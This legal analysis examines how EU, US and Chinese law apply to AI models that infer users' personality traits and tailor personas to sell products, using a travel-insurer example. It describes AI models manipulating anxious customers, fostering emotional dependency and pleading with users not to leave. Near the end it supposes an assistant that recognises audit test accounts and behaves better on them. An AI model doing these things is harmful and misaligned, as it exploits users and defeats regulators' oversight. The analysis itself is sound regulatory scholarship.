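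Without such a prompt, a regulator would need to show the effect, which is harder for personality matching than for a sales instruction. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the instruction to persuade accounted for at least 56% of sponsored choices (34.4 of every 61.2). In the earlier hypothetical, a matched persona raised the insurer's sales from 10% of customers to 14.6%, which shows only that at least 32% of the buyers would otherwise have declined. A court could use averages like these to find that the persona had more likely than not changed a particular customer's decision only if the persona had at least doubled sales.

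The case against the insurer is weakest on significant harm. The preamble describes this as a sufficiently important effect on someone's health or finances, and the Commission considers how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Wasting $140 is a nuisance for most people who can afford to fly. The Commission's chatbot examples are much more serious. In one, a wellbeing chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and urges them to exercise without rest or water, leading to heart attacks. In another, a companion app makes users emotionally dependent, which may lead to suicidal behaviour.

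A court could arguably add up the losses, because Article 5(1)(a) covers significant harm to a "group of persons" and the preamble states that harm can accumulate over time. If 100,000 anxious customers each wasted $140, they would together lose $14 million. However, it isn't clear that a court would treat many small losses as one significant harm, and the preamble exempts common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws.

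The more honest versions of the insurer's assistant would be unlikely to breach Article 5. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions but is open about its aims and gives people accurate information. They also do not treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself. An assistant that accurately described skiing cover to a skier who needed it would therefore probably comply, even if the insurer had secretly chosen its voice to help sell policies.

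### Whether neuroticism is a listed vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) seems to suit personality profiling better, because it concerns AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities and doesn't require a manipulative technique. But it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", and it too requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

High neuroticism is not one of the vulnerabilities listed in Article 5(1)(b). A customer with an anxiety disorder might qualify if her condition amounted to a disability, which in EU law means a long-term impairment that hinders a person's full participation in society. An insurer that targeted customers with the highest neuroticism scores would reach many such people. It could then be exploiting a disability without having tried to identify one, and its ignorance might not protect it, because Article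 5(1)(b) covers effects as well as objectives. This argument would be stronger against a system that singled out the most anxious 2% of customers than against one that divided them at the median.

The term "social or economic situation" is narrower than it sounds. The preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples. The Commission would also include some temporary conditions, such as unemployment or heavy debt, but in principle excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. By the same reasoning, being anxious in the week before a flight would not count. According to the Commission's guidelines, exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a), which has no list of protected conditions. A challenge to personality targeting under Article 5 would therefore do better to start with the technique used than with the user's personality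 trait.

### What Article 50 requires a user to be told

Article 50(1) requires the supplier of a chatbot to design it so that users learn by the start of the conversation that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. A company that puts an assistant into service under its own name can count as the supplier even if somebody else built it, so this duty may well fall on the insurer.

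The duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine has applied since 2 August 2026. *European Digital Compliance* (2026), an update from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Digital Omnibus as final. This package of amendments to the AI Act revised several of the Act's deadlines. Of the duties in Article 50, the Commission had proposed extra time only for the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

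The statement "I'm an AI assistant" would satisfy Article 50(1), which requires only the first of the five possible disclosures discussed earlier. The insurer would not have to tell her that the assistant has estimated her neuroticism, chosen its voice based on that estimate, or been instructed to sell.

Article 50(3) obliges a company to tell people when it uses a system that recognises emotions, or sorts people into categories, on the basis of biometric data, which means measurements of the body or of physical behaviour. The Act's preamble includes personality traits among the possible categories, so an insurer that sorted callers by personality from the sound of their voices would have to tell them. The rule would not cover an insurer that did the same from typed messages, because the words are not biometric data. This distinction seems arbitrary to the customer, since a typed complaint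 about sleepless nights can reveal as much as a trembling voice. The headset in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, which read heart rate and pupil size, would probably also come under this rule.

### Consumer law without the harm threshold

Consumer law is a greater concern for the insurer. The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) applies to any business that deals with consumers, whether or not it uses AI. The AI Act took its wording on material distortion from the directive, but the directive does not require significant harm. An unfair practice need only be likely to lead a consumer to make a purchase she wouldn't otherwise make, even one of $140.

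A court normally judges a practice by its effect on the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca*, a 2024 case about an Italian lender that offered insurance alongside its loans, the Court of Justice held that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's judgement. But the court did not treat offering loans and insurance together as unfair in itself, so framing an offer cleverly is not automatically illegal.

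If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable group, the court considers the average member of that group instead. The directive's grounds for vulnerability are mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity. An anxious traveller fits these grounds poorly, as she did those in Article 5(1)(b). Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, however, vulnerability includes circumstances as well as fixed characteristics, and a court may assess a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person the company targeted. The insurer could then hardly argue that a calmer customer would have seen through the pitch, since it chose the pitch because she was anxious.

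The insurer could break the directive in two more specific ways. The first is a misleading omission, which means leaving out material information that a consumer needs for an informed decision. The fact that she already has most of the cover looks like such information. The second is aggressive selling, which can involve undue influence. The 2021 guidance warns that using data about consumers' vulnerabilities to influence their purchases could count as undue influence. A regulator needs only the chat and the policy to prove the omission, but proving undue influence would probably require evidence of how the software used her profile. A competent regulator would therefore start with the omission and might not have to address personality.

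Insurers are also subject to the Insurance Distribution Directive (2016), which requires them to act honestly, fairly and in their customers' best interests. Before a sale, they must establish what the customer needs and propose only contracts consistent with those needs. Proposing cover she already has would be hard to reconcile with these duties, whatever voice the assistant used. A bookshop has no equivalent duty to its customers, so the travel insurer is a relatively easy case for EU law.

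### The neuroticism score as personal data

The GDPR applies even if the user declines the add-on, because it regulates the profile as well as the sale. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person's characteristics, such as their health, preferences or behaviour. Estimating the user's neuroticism is therefore profiling, and the estimate is personal data even though software inferred it.

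The insurer needs a legal ground for making the estimate. It could ask for her consent, or it could claim a legitimate interest, since direct marketing may count as one under the GDPR's preamble. It would then have to weigh that interest against hers, considering what she could reasonably expect. A customer asking about a missed connection might expect the insurer to look up her policy, but she would be unlikely to expect it to score her personality. The insurer also has to tell her what it uses her data for and give her a copy of the data if she asks. She could then challenge an inaccurate score.

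Health data has stronger protection than ordinary personal data. The Court of Justice interprets the category broadly, including sensitive facts that a company could deduce from innocuous ones. A user's remark that she had not been sleeping could well count as health data, and an insurer would then generally need her explicit consent before using it to sell her something. An estimate of her neuroticism based only on her writing style is less likely to count, although the insurer could use it for the same purpose.

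Her strongest right is under Article 21, which lets her object at any time, without giving a reason, to the use of her data for direct marketing, including related profiling. The insurer must then stop, and it can't weigh its interests against hers. A pitch aimed at one customer in her own chat is probably direct marketing. But the insurer could still profile her for other purposes, such as explaining her policy more gently, if it had a legal ground for that.

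The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by software, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing to insure someone could have such an effect, but choosing a reassuring voice seldom would.

### Why the platform rules miss the chat

The wording of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act seems to fit the insurer's case. It forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, regardless of how much harm they cause. Two other articles ban profiling-based advertising that uses sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, or that targets minors.

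All three articles bind only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store information from users and spread it to the public. They do not cover an insurer's private chat with a customer. As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, Article 25 also excludes practices that the consumer directive or the GDPR already covers, so it often would not apply even to a platform. If the insurer advertised on a social network, the network could not use data on anxiety disorders to select the audience, but the Digital Services Act does not ban selecting people by ordinary personality traits.

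### The Digital Fairness Act in December 2026

The European Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on it. The regulation would apply twelve months after it entered into force. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which, according to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), predates personalisation and the data economy.

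Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every business with an online interface. The ban would then cover the insurer, although a court might have to decide whether an assistant's choice of words is part of how a company designs or operates an interface. A similar rule already exists for financial services sold at a distance, and the new article would absorb it.

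The proposal does less about personalisation. Article 12 would ban profiled advertising that uses sensitive data or knowingly targets minors, much as the Digital Services Act does for platforms. The Commission's impact assessment preferred an option that would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in Article 12. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, a critical analysis for the German site netzpolitik.org, Meineck (2026) points out that advertisers could still sort adults by whether they shop compulsively or think of themselves as losers. Advertisers could presumably also have a category for anxious travellers.

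Article 13 concerns prices. Suppose the insurer charged anxious customers $160 for the add-on and everyone else $140. The article would forbid such harmful pricing only if the company knew "with reasonable certainty" that a customer was vulnerable or a minor, and companies would not have to collect more data to find out. Personality estimates are poorly suited to this test, because software that is right about 63% of customers may be profitable but gives hardly any certainty about a particular customer. The insurer could therefore deny that it knew more easily if its profiling were less accurate.

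The proposal also changes the definition of vulnerability. It keeps age and credulity, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, is less satisfied. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she stresses that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. A few bad nights before a holiday may not be grave enough to count under the new wording, so it could be narrower than the Commission's 2021 guidance.

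Article 17 is the most direct provision on chatbots. It addresses features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI. According to press accounts of an earlier draft, summarised in the Chinese news report *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (东方财富网, 2026), these interactions include AI that prolongs conversations by simulating a relationship. The proposal would also treat a decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision, even if the user buys nothing. A companion chatbot's messages urging the user not to leave would then be easier to challenge as an unfair practice.

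Mostly, though, companies would only have to let users turn such features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal expects companies to make the choice tiresome and then blame the law, as they did with cookie banners. A working switch could still be valuable in AI companions, because it could reduce the kind of steering that simulated users in the study by Kirk and colleagues could hardly change by asking.

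Another part of the proposal deals with AI agents that buy things for consumers. Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that users would choose whether to approve every contract, only some kinds, or none. He adds that a duty to inform users is meant to stop the agents from becoming "double agents". These articles probably wouldn't apply to the insurer's assistant, because it sells for the insurer rather than buying for the customer.

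Children might get much stronger protection from a separate proposal, the KIDS Act, which the Commission published on 17 September 2026. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. By default, they also could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations, or analysis derived from it, except for safety. This default would rule out most personality profiles built from chat histories, although the proposal does not mention personality. Roeingh notes that the proposal does not expressly address how companies train models, even though training can also lead chatbots to encourage dependency.

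### Enforcement, and whether the law leaves a gap

Regulators have barely used these laws against manipulative assistants. The clearest case is from Italy, whose data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the decision cited inadequate age checks. The authority also objected that the company lacked a proper legal ground for processing users' data. It did not have to decide whether Replika manipulated anyone. No published decision appears to apply Article 5 of the AI Act to an assistant's persona, so all the applications of that article above are predictions.

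Technology companies argue that the EU needs no further rules. Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already addresses these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025). The insurance example partly supports their argument. The insurer would probably break consumer and insurance law by selling the customer cover she already had, and might break data law by profiling her.

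The law firm Goodwin (2025) identifies a gap in the AI Act, under which most chatbots and customer service assistants have minimal obligations. This is largely because of the Act's harm threshold. Manipulation that causes each person a small financial loss, or makes her only somewhat less independent, is likely to fall below it. Consumer law covers many of these financial losses, but it applies only to commercial practices, so it would do little about an assistant that quietly changed someone's political views.

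Finding violations may be a bigger problem. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but observes that the practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness case by case through complex assessments. An adaptive assistant makes this harder, since an investigator would need the prompts, the profiles and the company's sales test results. The Commission's package would help in one respect by letting the Commission investigate some cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but a large fine will not deter an insurer that expects nobody to compare its chats.

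## United States and Chinese rules, and proposed duties of loyalty

The United States has no federal law on manipulative AI comparable to the EU's AI Act, so companies that sell through an adaptive persona are mostly subject to much older consumer law. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices and is enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The travel insurer would be largely exempt, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves most insurance regulation to the states, but a booking site running the same assistant would not have that exemption. For example, the site's software might judge a customer to be anxious, switch to a protective voice and sell her a $140 rebooking service that mostly duplicates rights her ticket already gives her.

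### Deceptive and unfair selling

A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC need not show that the practice actually misled any particular customer, as the campaign group Free Press (2026) points out in a comment to the agency. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The booking site, like the insurer in the EU, therefore could not rely on the reactions of calmer customers.

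The site's silence about her ticket is probably deceptive, since hardly anyone would knowingly pay for the same thing twice. The voice is harder to challenge. A soothing tone is neither true nor false, so the FTC would have to argue that it implied something false, such as that the assistant was advising her rather than selling to her.

A practice can be unfair without involving a falsehood. It must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, but it is unclear whether they can under the AI Act. In the earlier hypothetical, a matched persona raised sales from 10% of customers to 14.6%. For every 100,000 customers, that would be 4,600 extra sales, or $644,000 spent on a service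 that the buyers mostly already had.

The site's best defence is that she could have avoided the loss by reading her ticket or closing the chat. The FTC could answer that people can't guard against a technique they don't know about. In 2022 it obtained $245 million from Epic Games, partly because confusing buttons in Fortnite led players to buy things by accident. But an accidental purchase is easier to call unavoidable than one a customer has thought about. Under the 1980 policy, emotional harm alone is also ordinarily not enough, so an unfairness claim would be weak against a companion chatbot that makes its users dependent without costing them much money.

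Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but most states have similar consumer laws that their attorneys general, and often customers, can enforce. Eight states used such laws to sue OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

### What the FTC has done since 2025

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the company behind Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they tested the chatbots' safety, limited harm to children, warned users and parents, and made money from engagement. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published a report on the answers.

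A policy statement the FTC proposed on July 1, 2026 comes closer to addressing hidden sales goals. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Covington in Inside Privacy, explains the reasoning. The FTC says AI companies have led people to expect accurate, objective answers, so a company that deliberately designs a system to pursue some other objective without telling users may be deceiving them. The company could protect itself with a prominent disclosure, but not with a line in its terms of service.

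The proposal is mainly about politics. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) asked for examples of companies subverting AI "for ideological ends". Still, the reasoning would also apply to a general-purpose assistant with secret instructions to promote a sponsor's products, like the persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment. The reasoning applies less well to the booking site, because people expect a shop's assistant to sell what the shop sells. It also depends on intentional design, so it might not cover an assistant that learned to alarm anxious customers because those customers rewarded it.

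In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that what the FTC calls steering is what the Supreme Court calls editing, which the First Amendment protects. He adds that the proposal identifies no deceived consumers. This is a serious objection to policing a chatbot's political slant but a much weaker one to policing hidden selling, because American courts protect advertising less than other speech and don't protect misleading advertising at all.

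The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, as it confirmed on September 30. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the first news reports did not describe the specific conduct being investigated. In late October the agency ordered Delta, Walmart, Instacart and others to explain whether their prices vary with customers' personal data (Durbin, 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*). Delta and JetBlue replied that they do not use personal data to set individual prices. A company that charged everyone $140 but put more pressure on anxious customers could truthfully give the same answer.

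### What the state companion laws require

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All twelve require some notice that the user is talking to an AI and a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. They differ more on manipulation, as three of them and a newer New York law illustrate:

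| Law | Systems covered | Required notice | Limits on manipulation | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | That it is an AI, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors get reminders every three hours | None | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York, Article 47 | Systems that simulate a relationship by remembering users, raising emotions unprompted and discussing personal matters | That it is not human, at the start and every three hours | None | Attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |
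| Washington, HB 2225 (from January 2027) | Chatbots that sustain a relationship | That it is not human, every three hours, or hourly for minors | No manipulative engagement techniques with minors | Users and the attorney general |
| New York, Article 48 (from January 2027) | Nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses | None, but operators must check users' ages | No flattery, emotional appeals or reuse of older personal information with minors | Attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation |

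A chatbot falls under the two older laws partly because it adapts, but neither law requires a company to disclose the adaptation. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) refers to "adaptive, human-like responses". *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), which created Article 47, covers only systems that use earlier conversations and users' preferences to personalise the interaction. In both states, a company that has told users they are talking to a machine does not have to tell them it has scored their personalities.

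The 2026 laws begin to regulate the persona itself. Washington's law requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when the user is a minor (Mayer Brown, 2026). A legislative draft, the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, defined these as techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. One listed example, quoted in IAPP's *A View from DC*, is asking for gifts or in-app purchases as though the relationship depended on them. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that Oregon has similar limits and that complying with California's law is not enough. Oregon also lets users sue (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*).

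Colorado's law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence" when the user is a minor. Under draft rules from August 2026, the state's attorney general would judge a company partly by how well it tested and monitored its safeguards and whether it fixed any problems it found.

New York's governor signed Article 48 on October 28, 2026. The bill's amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve kinds of forbidden features. With minors, a chatbot may not flatter, present personal opinions, or imply that it has a professional relationship with the user, so even a "coach" persona might be illegal. It also may not use personal matters the user mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. This would stop a company from building a profile of a teenager over months, though not from responding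 to her mood in the current conversation. Companies must treat each user as a minor until they have checked the user's age.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of these categories are so broad or undefined that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins. With flattery, for example, a regulator would have to read a student's essay to know whether a chatbot's praise for it was deserved.

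### Where shopping and general assistants fall

The booking site's assistant would escape nearly all of these laws, because all twelve except Hawaii's make exceptions for business uses. But California's exception applies to a bot used "only" for purposes such as customer service. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned companies about a hotel concierge bot so likeable that guests keep talking to it and perhaps book a better room. If the bot also chatted about guests' loneliness, the hotel would struggle to argue that it was used only for customer service. Article 48 is stricter and exempts a sales assistant only if it cannot discuss anything else.

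General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. California's definition depends on a chatbot's capabilities rather than its main use, so it could plausibly include ChatGPT. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, subject to exceptions. Washington's law excludes general virtual assistants, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

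These boundaries make sense for laws about loneliness and self-harm, but the state companion laws do almost nothing to limit the manipulation of adults who are buying something.

### A notice about personal data

Another New York law requires companies to disclose personalisation, but only of prices. Since November 2025, a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price has had to display this notice beside it: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Insurers are exempt. The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. In October 2025, a federal judge dismissed a free-speech challenge by retailers, ruling that the state could require a plain factual statement.

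An equivalent notice for assistants might read, "This recommendation was written using our estimate of your personality." Like the price notice, it would be short, factual and hard to hide in a privacy policy. Lawmakers would have to define carefully when it is required. A price either depends on personal data or doesn't, but a chatbot adapts every reply to what the user has typed, and users would soon ignore a notice that appeared on every reply. A sensible rule would require the notice when an assistant uses a stored profile or an inferred trait to recommend a purchase.

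Its effect would probably be modest, since warnings about tailored political advertisements did little to reduce their appeal. The price notice is more useful because a buyer can check the price elsewhere, while someone who learns that a pitch fits her personality has no other pitch to compare it with.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from some states. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws RAISE the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that an executive order does not override state law the way an act of Congress can. The order also excluded child-safety laws from the national legislation it asked officials to draft, which suggests most AI companion laws were not its main target.

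In its July proposal, the FTC argues that federal consumer law may override state laws that make a company steer its model's answers away from what users expect. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the proposal as guidance, not a rule, so courts would have to decide whether the theory is right. Even if they accepted it, requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human would hardly make their answers less accurate, and banning flattery should make them more accurate.

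In late October, Levy said Congress was doing little to regulate AI while states continued to pass laws. California had enacted a package of child-protection laws the month before, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

### China's draft on human-like AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures for human-like interactive AI services on December 27, 2025. They cover services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication style, and that interact emotionally with users in China. The main restrictions protect adults as well as children, unlike the American limits on manipulation.

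The draft forbids emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health. It also forbids inducing users to make unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". Providers may not design services with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or getting them addicted. They must remind users that they are talking to an AI and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. A companion service must be easy to leave, which would rule out the kind of pleading De Freitas and colleagues found in popular apps.

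The clause on unreasonable decisions fits the booking site better than anything in the state companion laws, if a protective voice counts as emotional interaction. But the draft does not define an unreasonable decision, so officials have wide discretion. An official might think it foolish to pay $140 for peace of mind, even if a nervous traveller finds it reasonable.

The draft also requires providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. Detecting growing dependence requires monitoring users, but the resulting profiles would also help a seller manipulate them. The final rules may differ from the draft.

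### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want to regulate whose interests an assistant serves rather than what it discloses. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued that companies that collect sensitive data from people who depend on them should have duties like those of doctors and lawyers. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, proposed forbidding companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

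Under a duty of loyalty, the booking site would have to tell its customer what her ticket already covers, even if it had disclosed its sales goal. She would benefit even if she did not understand personality profiling. The duty would also apply to a company that gave every customer the same protective voice, whereas a rule about personalisation would not.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a company that makes its money by exploiting users' data and attention can't serve both shareholders and users. A full duty of loyalty would also be hard to apply to shops, because nobody expects a shop to recommend a cheaper rival. Lawmakers could therefore impose the full duty only on assistants that present themselves as advisers or confidants, and give shops a lesser duty not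 to use customers' disclosures against them.

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a similar rule, which would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Firms complained that the rule was far too broad, and the agency withdrew it in 2025.

To enforce a duty of loyalty, a regulator could test the assistant with customers whose best choice is to buy nothing and count how often it tells them so. It could also demand records of the company's sales experiments to see whether the company measured anything besides revenue when choosing the assistant's voice.

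### A right to an unadapted version

Chinese law contains a version of this right. Under rules on recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022, companies must let users either choose results that do not depend on their personal characteristics or turn the recommendations off. Users can also delete the labels a company has attached to them. It is uncertain whether these rules cover an assistant's tone.

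"Unadapted" needs a definition for an assistant, because a language model can't answer a question without responding to the person who asked it. A workable definition is that stored profiles, inferred traits and individual persona settings are switched off, and the model uses only the current conversation and the facts needed to answer, such as the customer's booking. The customer could then ask about the rebooking service with adaptation on and off and see whether the advice changed.

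Few people change default settings, so the right would mainly help those who were already suspicious. The unadapted version could also be just as manipulative. The e-book chatbot sold sponsored books very effectively without using anyone's personality scores. Some users would also lose an explanation that suited them. Compliance, at least, is easy to check. With adaptation turned off, an inspector can ask the same question from accounts with different histories, and the answers should not differ systematically. The law would also have to stop companies from charging more for the unadapted version or making it worse.

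### A ban on using inferred traits for sales

A legislature could instead forbid companies to use inferred personality traits to sell things, while still allowing them to explain a policy more gently to someone who seems worried. The regulator would not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the persona changed a decision. The ban would also cost honest businesses little, since the experiments suggest that personality matching adds little to sales. (For the same reason, it might not protect customers very much.)

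California's privacy law offers a starting point because it already treats inferences about a person's psychological trends as personal information. But a ban aimed only at using data for marketing could violate the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. The Court objected that Vermont had singled out marketers while letting others use the same records. A rule that restricted most uses of inferred traits, with exceptions for services the user asked for, would have a better chance of being upheld.

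Even a valid ban would be hard to apply to a language model. An inspector can find a stored neuroticism score or a steering vector set for each customer. But a model may respond to anxious wording without recording a trait anywhere, especially if its developer trained it on sales. The ban would also leave companies free to tailor arguments to a customer's age, income or destination, which seem more useful for persuasion than her personality. A regulator would therefore need to examine what the assistant tells different people as well as the company's database.

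### Records that allow comparison

A company could keep a record of each sales conversation, including the system prompt, the persona settings, any inferred traits and the recommendation. Independent auditors could then compare what anxious and calm customers heard about the same product, which customers can't do themselves. Levy reports that a California law signed in September 2026 applies part of this idea to children, requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to them and submit to an independent audit.

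The comparison requires relatively few conversations if the difference is large. Suppose the assistant recommends the rebooking service to 30% of anxious-seeming customers and 20% of calm ones, all with the same ticket. An auditor would need about 290 conversations from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance threshold. If the figures were 22% and 20%, the auditor would need about 6,500 from each. Random sampling would be a poor way to find a small targeted group. If the assistant treated only 2% of users differently, a sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 of them, so auditors would need the company's own labels to identify those users' conversations.

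Auditors could also use test accounts, which expose no real customer's data. However, a company might recognise the accounts and have its assistant behave better on them, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. Records of real conversations are harder to fake on a large scale, particularly if the company must store them as they happen and regulators can punish it for altering them.

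The main objection to keeping such records is privacy. A file of frightened questions and estimated neuroticism scores would be valuable to thieves, and a company that had never labelled its customers should not have to start. The law could require companies to keep only the labels they already use, delete the records after about a year, and let auditors examine them on the company's own systems with names removed. Customers' messages could still identify them, so auditors would need a duty of confidentiality. An audit could also find that customers were treated differently without showing that the treatment was wrong. For example, anxious customers might hear more about rebooking because they ask more about missed flights, so the auditor would have to compare customers who had asked the same thing.
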